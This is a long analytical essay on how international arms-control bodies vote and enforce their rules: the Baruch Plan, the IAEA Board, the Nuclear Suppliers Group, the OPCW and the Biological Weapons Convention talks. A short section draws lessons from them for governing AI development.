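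This argument is convincing for a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, since no vote could have made it safe to punish either of them. It is weaker for a violation by a small country with a powerful ally. If inspectors had caught Poland with a secret plant, a Soviet veto could have blocked lawful sanctions even though the Soviet Union had broken no rule. Wallace's legal point was also less simple than he made it sound, because the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and building a secret plant does not qualify as one.

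Even in such a case, removing the veto would have had limited effect, because a great power can refuse to recognise sanctions it could not block, as Russia and China did after the Iran snapback. A veto over inspection would have done more damage than a veto over punishment, because without inspectors other governments might never learn of a violation. Gromyko's concession of February 1947 therefore addressed the more important point, although he left the inspectors' powers unclear.

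The order of the stages gave the United States protection that did not depend on votes, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The survey formally covered every country, but the main things the Americans did not know were the Soviet Union's uranium reserves and the state of its research. Wallace compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. The Americans would keep their bombs during the survey and could abandon the plan afterwards without losing much.

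### The vote and the end of the plan

On 13 November 1946 the Commission decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch submitted his proposed findings on 5 December, and Gromyko forwarded them to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The Americans pressed for a vote. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands were about to leave the Council and would lose their Commission seats at the same time.

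The Commission adopted its report on 30 December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, the report recommended a treaty that all UN members could join on fair and equitable terms, with no permanent member able to veto the new authority's work. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Gromyko again called removing the veto a violation of the Charter, and that observers expected him to fight the change in the Security Council.

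The Commission reached a decision only six and a half months after Baruch's speech, but without the Soviet Union, the country whose agreement the plan most needed. The Soviet Union did not have to vote against the report because it could refuse to sign the treaty.

Talks continued for more than a year. In May 1948 the Commission's majority accepted an American proposal to suspend its work. The Ukrainian delegate, Dmitri Manuilsky, objected when the UN Security Council discussed the suspension in June. The Soviet Union then vetoed an American draft that would have approved the Commission's findings. The Council still sent the reports to the Assembly, by 9 votes to 0 with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 22 June 1948* (1948).

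In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan over Soviet opposition. It also asked the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada to consult on whether they had any basis for agreement. The universal body had approved a system it could not put into effect, so it returned the problem to a small group that included the United States and the Soviet Union. The group did not reach an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952.

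### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. The veto clause is among the weaker explanations. Baruch had told the American public so often that the clause was essential that he had little room to compromise. But the first detailed attack on his plan in Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, concentrated on the plan's stages. Its writer asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition, an objection that dropping the veto clause would not have answered.

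Inspection was a more serious obstacle. American officials wanted enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme. The same access would have revealed where Soviet plants were, and some American generals openly favoured destroying them before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In the late 1940s American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. More thorough inspections would have reassured the United States but also made the Soviet Union easier to attack, whichever body ran them and however that body voted.

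Stalin may not have wanted an agreement on any terms. He sped up the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. His testimony is strong, but he was defending his government's record, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

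The Americans had their own reasons to prefer no agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which other officials could not examine. The leading science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Many American officials also doubted that a country ruined by war could afford the project. Yet a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman puts Soviet economic output in 1946 at roughly fourteen times the full cost of the American programme.

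Secrecy hid the size of the American arsenal even from the people planning to use it. One war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. If the talks failed, both sides would go on building, and American officials thought this much safer than it was.

Better information might have made American officials bargain harder for an agreement, but it might also have strengthened the case for a preventive attack by showing how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policy would have saved the plan.

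Distrust between the American and Soviet governments made this worse. They quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned American opinion against sharing atomic information. By the middle of the year, the Truman administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating to put the blame for failure on Moscow. But distrust explains less than the inspection problem does. The same governments had agreed on the UN Charter and on the Commission itself, neither of which required them to reveal military secrets.

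Stalin's commitment to a bomb and the danger of inspection seem enough to explain the Baruch Plan's failure. The veto dispute probably affected mainly how each side explained that failure publicly. Baruch could blame the Soviet Union for wanting to protect violators, and Gromyko could blame the United States for wanting to rewrite the UN Charter.

### A precedent for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan because they expected governments to face similar choices over AI. They find it most encouraging that the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, formally offered to give them up after Hiroshima, although many of the officials behind the offer were only weakly committed to it. Their study also suggests that support for such a plan is easiest to win after a visible catastrophe and can fade within months. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, made his strongest appeal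 for cooperation with the Soviet Union just before he retired, so Zaidi and Dafoe advise reformers to look for allies among officials who are about to leave office.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against pushing the comparison with AI too far, since the Baruch Plan is only one case. They expect AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear plants and its dangers harder to recognise in advance. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled atomic research in the 1940s. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage.

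These differences make the Acheson-Lilienthal design difficult to copy. The consultants could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as a warning because uranium had few other uses. Computer chips have many uses, so an inspector who found a data centre would have to judge what a lawful facility was doing, which is the problem the consultants had tried to avoid. An international authority could try to own only the largest data centres, but it would have to lower the size threshold as smaller ones became more capable.

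*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing AI treaties to make this politically easier. That fits Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors, but he also had reason to fear that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets, and more tactful treaty language would not have removed that fear. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments took the more limited approach in 1957, when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear plants without owning them.

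## The nuclear agency's board and the suppliers' club

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has both a small council and a universal plenary. A Board of Governors with 35 member states runs the agency, and a General Conference of all members, about 180 by 2025, meets once a year. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, after the Baruch Plan failed, mainly to share nuclear material and knowledge for peaceful use. Countries that received help would let inspectors check that none of it went into weapons, a system known as safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended safeguards to all nuclear material in every treaty member without nuclear weapons.

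The agency's inspectors can raise an alarm after a country has bought a plant, but they cannot stop the sale. In 1975 a few exporting countries therefore set up a supplier club, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, outside the agency.

### Seats for advanced technology

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium and other source materials. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice this produces 13 designated seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, 20 of them by regional quota. Elected members cannot serve two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same countries every year. Using the agency's archives, Mayhew (2026) reports in *A Long and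 Tiresome Journey* that the United States acknowledged in 1969 that the Board already had eleven "de facto permanent members".

No member of the Board has a veto. The budget needs two thirds of those present and voting, and almost everything else needs a simple majority. Abstentions do not count, so a proposal can pass with 15 votes in favor, 14 against and six abstentions.

The Board has most of the power. It supervises the inspectors and alone decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The General Conference, where each member has one vote, can discuss anything but mostly makes recommendations. It can admit or suspend a member only if the Board recommends it, and it can send the budget back but cannot write its own. The Conference also approves the agency's reports to the UN, except reports that a country has violated safeguards, which is the most serious charge the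 agency can bring.

### The bargain of 1956

The American draft of 1955 proposed a Board of 16 countries, six elected and ten designated because they contributed the most technical help and nuclear material. Israel said that no other major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared a new division of nations into unequal groups. Belgium, which controlled the uranium mines of the Congo, replied that the agency could not exist without the producing countries and that these countries had a right to seats.

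Twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, India and Brazil, revised the draft in Washington in the first half of 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" in the past. India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the group adopted India's list with slight changes.

Under the final formula, the Board had 23 members. Five were the most advanced countries in the world, and five more led regions that had none of those five. Three seats went to other uranium producers and a supplier of technical help, and the Conference elected the other ten members. The regional rule gave India a seat, which it has kept ever since, and put Brazil, South Africa, Australia and Japan on the first Board. The court proposed at The Hague in 1907 had failed partly because Brazil would not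 accept a place below the great powers. Under India's formula, a country in Brazil's position only had to lead its own region to get a seat.

Countries with less advanced nuclear technology gained less, since designated members still had 13 of the 23 seats. Africa and the Middle East formed a single region, whose designated seat went to South Africa. At the conference that adopted the Statute in New York that autumn, Egypt and three other countries proposed an amendment to guarantee the region two elected seats. According to South Africa's later account, the amendment failed on a tied vote.

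The plenary then made the problem worse. In 1957 it elected Egypt but not Morocco, the region's other candidate. In 1961 it approved extra seats for Africa and the Middle East but, at the same session, again failed to elect an African country. The Board tried to make up for this by inviting Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The region's countries had an equal vote in the Conference, but this had not helped them because the majority kept passing them over. Africa and the Middle East got their three guaranteed elected seats only when the amendment took effect in 1963.

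Technical capacity has proved a less objective test than it sounds. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but was an apartheid state. In the 1990s a group of experts found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. An advantage of the vague test is that the Board can replace a designated member without amending the Statute, whereas the UN Charter names the permanent members of the Security Council.

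### The enlargement that never took effect

The NPT gave the agency far more to inspect, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted more say over the inspections. In 1970 the General Conference voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, to enlarge the Board to 34 members. The change abolished the special seats for uranium producers and more than doubled the original number of elected members. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend a designated seat for it. By then, countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

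| Year | Agency members | Designated seats | Elected seats | Share of members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 13 | 10 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 13 | 12 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 12 | 22 | 33% |
| 2025 | about 180 | 13 | 22 | 19% |
| 2025, with the 1999 amendment | about 180 | 18 | 25 | 24% |

In October 1999, members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats. The amendment still needs acceptance by two thirds of all members, and IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances when 120 were needed. Only eight countries accepted it between 2017 and 2025. The threshold, which was 96 in 2007, rises as new members join, and it has recently risen slightly faster than the number of acceptances.

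The second condition is that the Board and the Conference each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list assigning every member to a region. Arab governments had refused to have Israel in the Middle East group before a peace settlement, and no such list exists. According to Mayhew, twelve members still belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan was in this position for three decades. In 2025 it threatened to run against the Philippines for a seat reserved for the Far East, and the Far East group then admitted it.

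No IAEA member can block an amendment to the agency's statute alone, as a permanent member of the Security Council can with the UN Charter, yet the Board has been the same size since 1984. Most of the members that would have a better chance of a seat on a larger Board have not formally accepted the amendment to enlarge it, which suggests that many of them do not care much about it. Some also think the amendment is out of date.

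### Iran before the Board

If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article sets no deadline, and the Board has twice found Iran in breach without reporting it at the same time.

Inspectors learned in 2002 and 2003 that Iran had hidden work on uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The Board held back while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension. After Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, the Board voted on 24 September to find it in non-compliance. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) shows 22 votes in favour, one against (Venezuela) and 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic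 of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), left the "timing and content" of the report for later.

Russia and China changed their votes in February 2006. Kerr explains in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* that they had agreed with the Western governments that the Board would report Iran, but the Security Council would not act until after the Board's March meeting. The day after the vote, Iran ended the extra inspections it had voluntarily accepted. A week later it began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enrichment. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop and imposed sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching.

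Votes on the Board also depend on bargains made elsewhere. India voted against Iran both times, although it had good relations with Tehran. It was then seeking a nuclear trade agreement with the United States, and in January 2006 the American ambassador said publicly that the agreement would fail in Congress if India did not vote with Washington on Iran.

| Date | For, against, abstaining | Russia and China | Decision | Aftermath |
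|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | Abstained | Found non-compliance | Board put off the report |
| February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | For | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Iran cut cooperation; UN sanctions from December |
| June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Against | Found non-compliance | Iran announced a new enrichment plant; Israel attacked the next day |
| November 2025 | 19, 3, 12 | Against | Demanded access and information | Iran cancelled a plan to resume inspections |
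| June 2026 | 21, 3, 10 | Against | Repeated the demand | No access to bombed sites |
| September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Against | Reported Iran to the Security Council | No access to bombed sites |

The finding of 12 June 2025 concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Two members, Paraguay and Venezuela, could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June, and the United States soon joined. The Board's vote probably did not cause the attack, since UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025) mentions earlier reports that one was coming. But the timing gave Iran a reason to treat the agency as part of the campaign against it.

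Iran then suspended cooperation. It agreed in September 2025 on steps towards new inspections, but formally cancelled the agreement after the Board's November resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Over the next year, inspectors occasionally visited undamaged sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, they had inspected only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

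Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but nobody has verified this. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

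The Western governments say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answers that blaming Iran for the breakdown confuses cause and effect and punishes the victim of an attack (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran has a case for restricting visits after June 2025, since its plants were under inspection when they were bombed and no government has promised not to bomb them again. But the bombing does not explain why Iran failed to account for the uranium traces in the six years before the first strike.

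Because no member has a veto, the Board can find a violation even when two nuclear powers, Russia and China, object. The next step depends on the Security Council, where both can veto. The majorities that referred Iran to the Council in February 2006 and September 2026 differed by only four votes, but the first included Russia and China and the second did not. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the second referral "an exercise in futility".

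### Seven exporters in London

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting secretly in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports.

The NPT already had a committee of exporters, but France did not join the treaty until 1992. A club outside the treaty could include France, which was then arranging to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. France dropped the sale in 1978, largely under American pressure. The Soviet Union and its Cold War opponents were on the same side in the club, because none of them wanted a competitor to win orders by setting looser conditions.

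The group had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978. The guidelines include a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors, and equipment specially designed for making nuclear fuel or bomb material. When a member exports anything on the list, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive. The government must also accept IAEA safeguards on the item, protect it from theft, and impose the same terms on anyone it resells to. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

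The group held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991. Inspectors then discovered how far Iraq had advanced a secret bomb programme, partly with ordinary industrial machinery bought from companies in member countries. In 1992 the group added a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and other industrial uses. It also agreed to supply trigger-list items only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Members could agree quickly because they did not need a new treaty, but they had waited for a serious failure before acting.

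### From protest to membership

Many developing countries called the group a cartel that broke the NPT's promise of access to peaceful technology. Argentina and Brazil, which had not joined the treaty, saw the controls as an attempt to keep them dependent on richer countries. Both built enrichment plants in secret. Argentina announced its success in 1983 and Brazil in 1987.

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil changed course. They created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants and agreed to let the IAEA inspect all of them too. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996. The export controls had made their programmes slower and more expensive, and membership offered easier trade. Argentina was also selling research reactors abroad, so it stood to benefit from common rules for sellers. However, both countries had learned to enrich uranium while the controls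 were in place. The return of civilian government and the end of their military rivalry probably did more to change their policies.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and still decides by consensus. If each member were independently 90% likely to accept a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be about 48% with seven members but only 0.6% with 48. India's case shows how far real decisions depart from this calculation and why the largest members matter most.

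In 2005 President George W. Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT and would keep its weapons and some reactors outside safeguards. The group, which exporters had formed in response to an earlier Indian nuclear test, had prohibited such sales since 1992, so Bush needed all 45 of its members at the time to agree to an exception. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others wanted conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. After heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement repeating its voluntary moratorium on tests, they accepted a waiver without that clause on 6 September 2008.

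India applied to join the group in 2016. Most members supported it, but China insisted that a new member must belong to the NPT, or that the group must first agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty. Pakistan, China's close partner, had applied at almost the same time. Several smaller members shared the concern about the NPT, but China has been the main obstacle. The consensus rule gives Ireland and China the same formal power to block a decision, but Ireland gave way within days when the United States pressed it, while China has held out for ten years.

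Consensus also lets a member block action against itself. China joined the group in 2004 and then agreed to sell Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them. Other members disputed this, but the group has no means of punishing a member, and if it had, China could have blocked its use.

### Which outsiders complied

Roughly 145 members of the IAEA have no seat on its Board. Nearly all of them accept inspections, which are a small burden for most because they do not want to build a bomb. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours are not building one, and help with medicine, farming and power. Many resent the Board's composition. Iran complained in 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent" membership of advanced countries. Even so, disputes over seats have not led countries to stop accepting inspections.

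The Board has found few countries in violation, and its findings have worked best when the government concerned had already decided to cooperate or when great powers were united against it. Romania in 1992 and Libya in 2004 corrected violations that they had disclosed themselves after a change of government or policy. Iraq submitted in 1991 because it had lost a war. North Korea, which the Board reported in 1993, later expelled the inspectors and built nuclear weapons. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected reactor that Israel had already destroyed, and the Security Council took no action.

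The suppliers' club does not need an outsider's cooperation in the same way, because its members can refuse to sell. Refusal works better for complete reactors, which few countries can make, than for smaller parts, as the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan showed. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan could then buy valves, special steel and electrical equipment from European companies instead of a complete enrichment plant. The trigger list would have covered a complete plant, but much of what Pakistan bought was not on it.

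Khan's network later sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The centrifuge Iran started in February 2006 was a P-1, a model based on the network's designs. For Libya, Khan's partners had parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, both outside the club. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the German ship BBC China to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

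A wider membership would have closed only some of these routes. Khan also relied on businessmen from Germany and Switzerland and on workshops in Turkey and South Africa, and all four countries were members by 2000. Resolution 1540 extended export controls to every UN member in 2004. But Malaysia, which had called the case isolated, did not pass a comprehensive law on exports of strategic goods until 2010.

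## Equal-vote treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Countries with advanced nuclear industries keep their seats on the IAEA's Board year after year, and only members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group write the group's rules. Three weapons treaties instead give every party an equal vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, eight countries have destroyed all the stocks they declared. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectors, because its members decide by consensus and have never all accepted an inspection system. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them.

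### An elected council with no veto

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All 193 members sit in its plenary, the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year. Each member has one vote under Article VIII of the convention. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to give delegations time to compromise. If they still disagree, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide.

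The Conference elects an Executive Council of 41 members, which supervises the inspectors and deals with suspected violations. Members serve for two years, and the treaty divides the seats among regions. As a rule, each region should give some of its seats to the countries in the region with the largest chemical industries, though it may also consider other factors.

| Region | Seats | Of which for large chemical industries |
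|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 10 | 5 |
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Asia and Latin America in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

The industrial seats resemble the designated seats on the IAEA's Board, but countries must be elected to them. In practice the United States, China, Germany and other large producers have sat on the Council almost continuously. No member has a veto. A decision of substance needs the votes of two thirds of all the Council's members, or 28, so any 14 members can block one by voting against it or abstaining.

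### What the largest owners had already agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union could accept majority voting because they had already settled the main question. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Together, those stocks made up more than 90% of the chemical weapons that governments later declared. The following year Bush dropped a plan to keep a small reserve. Diplomats then finished the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of about 40 countries that works by consensus, so either power could have blocked it.

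Destroying the weapons took much longer than the treaty allowed. The deadline was April 2007, extendable to April 2012, and Russia, the United States and Libya missed even the extended date. In December 2011 the Conference voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them finish late if they reported regularly on their progress. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The total destroyed was 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Declaring the late countries in breach would not have sped up the work, which in the United States had run into local opposition to burning nerve agents.

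In Syria, too, the same two powers reached a deal before the Executive Council acted. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed in mid-September on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The Executive Council and the UN Security Council both approved the plan 13 days later. Syria joined the treaty, and the last of the chemicals it had declared for removal left the country the following June.

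### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The member sends the request to the Executive Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and notifies the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

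The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

This reverses the usual default. Suppose both countries sit on the Council, leaving 39 members to vote, and 30 of them oppose the inspection while nine want it. If inspections needed approval under the Council's ordinary two-thirds rule, the request would fail by 19 votes. Under Article IX the inspection goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes.

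The accused government still keeps some control once the inspectors arrive. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, while the inspectors watch the exits. The United States has gone further with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on American soil for national security reasons, although the treaty contains no such exception.

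No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused government had used the delay before their arrival to clean up, the inspection would seem to clear a guilty government. The accused could also retaliate with a request of its own, and the Council can consider making an accuser that abused the procedure pay part of the cost.

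Governments have therefore chosen milder steps. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. In November 2026, Britain asked Sudan to investigate alleged chemical attacks in its civil war, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

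The procedure may still deter some cheating, since a government cannot rely on its allies to stop an inspection, but nobody can measure this effect. Because inspections go ahead by default, the government requesting one does not need to win over a majority. But a government must still be willing to make the accusation, and each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

### How Russia lost its votes and its seat

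In late 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. Russia's opponents then turned to the OPCW's plenary, the Conference of the States Parties. Britain led the call for a special session after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. On 27 June the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

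Russia argued that only the Security Council could do this. Supporters relied on the Conference's power to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The 82 countries that voted in favor were fewer than half of the members, but the Conference does not count abstentions or absences. The same proposal would have been more likely to fail in the Executive Council, where a 2016 decision condemning Syria had passed with exactly the 28 votes it needed.

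In April 2020 the new investigators reported that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. President Bashar al-Assad's government still did not comply, and real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The OPCW could identify who was responsible and suspend privileges, but only the Security Council could have forced Syria to comply, and Russia protected Syria there.

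Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when it received 65 votes and needed 66. It failed to regain the seat in each of the next three years. In November 2026 Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that a state that systematically violates the treaty cannot oversee it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*). Britain and Ukraine accuse Russian troops of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the treaty forbids, but Russia denies it.

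In TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026), a Russian envoy complained that outsiders were overriding Eastern Europe's choice of its own representatives. The treaty gives this complaint some support, since it requires each region to designate its members. But the Conference elects them, so it has to choose when a region puts forward more candidates than it has seats.

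TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026) reports another Russian complaint, that a group of military allies now holds more than a third of the Council's seats. If they vote together, they can block any decision of substance, though they need many other votes to pass one.

The Security Council could not have removed Russia in this way, because the UN Charter guarantees Russia's seat. An elected council can exclude a powerful member that breaks the rules, but that member then has less reason to cooperate. Russia has so far remained in the OPCW. Asian countries are asking for more seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. The treaty allows the Conference to review the Council's composition if a majority of the Council requests it, once members have destroyed their weapons and production plants.

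### Six years of talks on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but it created no organisation to check compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted part of it in 1992.

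Negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide for inspections, began in 1995. About 55 countries took part, working by consensus. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that in late July speakers representing more than 50 of the countries supported using the compromise as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July the American envoy, Donald Mahley, rejected the text, "even with changes".

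Mahley mainly argued, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), that inspections suited to chemistry would not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and might expose company secrets and American defences against biological attack.

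This is a serious technical objection, similar to the one the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants raised in 1946 against inspecting national uranium mines. But American officials drew different conclusions from it. In *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, Whitehair and Brugger quote Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Bill Clinton's White House, as saying that his government would have "embraced" the protocol.

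Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not agree on a final report because they disagreed over whether it should blame the Americans. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by the analyst Richard Guthrie, argues that the consensus rule halted the work and that without it the talks could have continued, as several delegates wanted.

Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to define how much of a dangerous germ a laboratory could hold without suspicion, and had at first proposed that only the Security Council should authorise investigations. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the Australia Group, a club of countries that supply chemical and biological goods. Because the talks required consensus, any of these countries could have blocked the protocol until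 the others accepted its demands.

Ward's account strengthens the case against the consensus rule, since it adds several more countries that could have used the rule to block a protocol. A majority could have finished a protocol in 2001 without the United States. Its members would then have had the right to inspect one another, but not the country with the most extensive biodefence programme in the talks. Russia, which Western governments suspected of still breaking the original ban, might also have stayed out.

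### Five working days left

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to try again, with 60 working days over four years. Its seven topics include verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group also works by consensus. Delegations had formally agreed on about half of its draft report by December 2025, according to Guthrie. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

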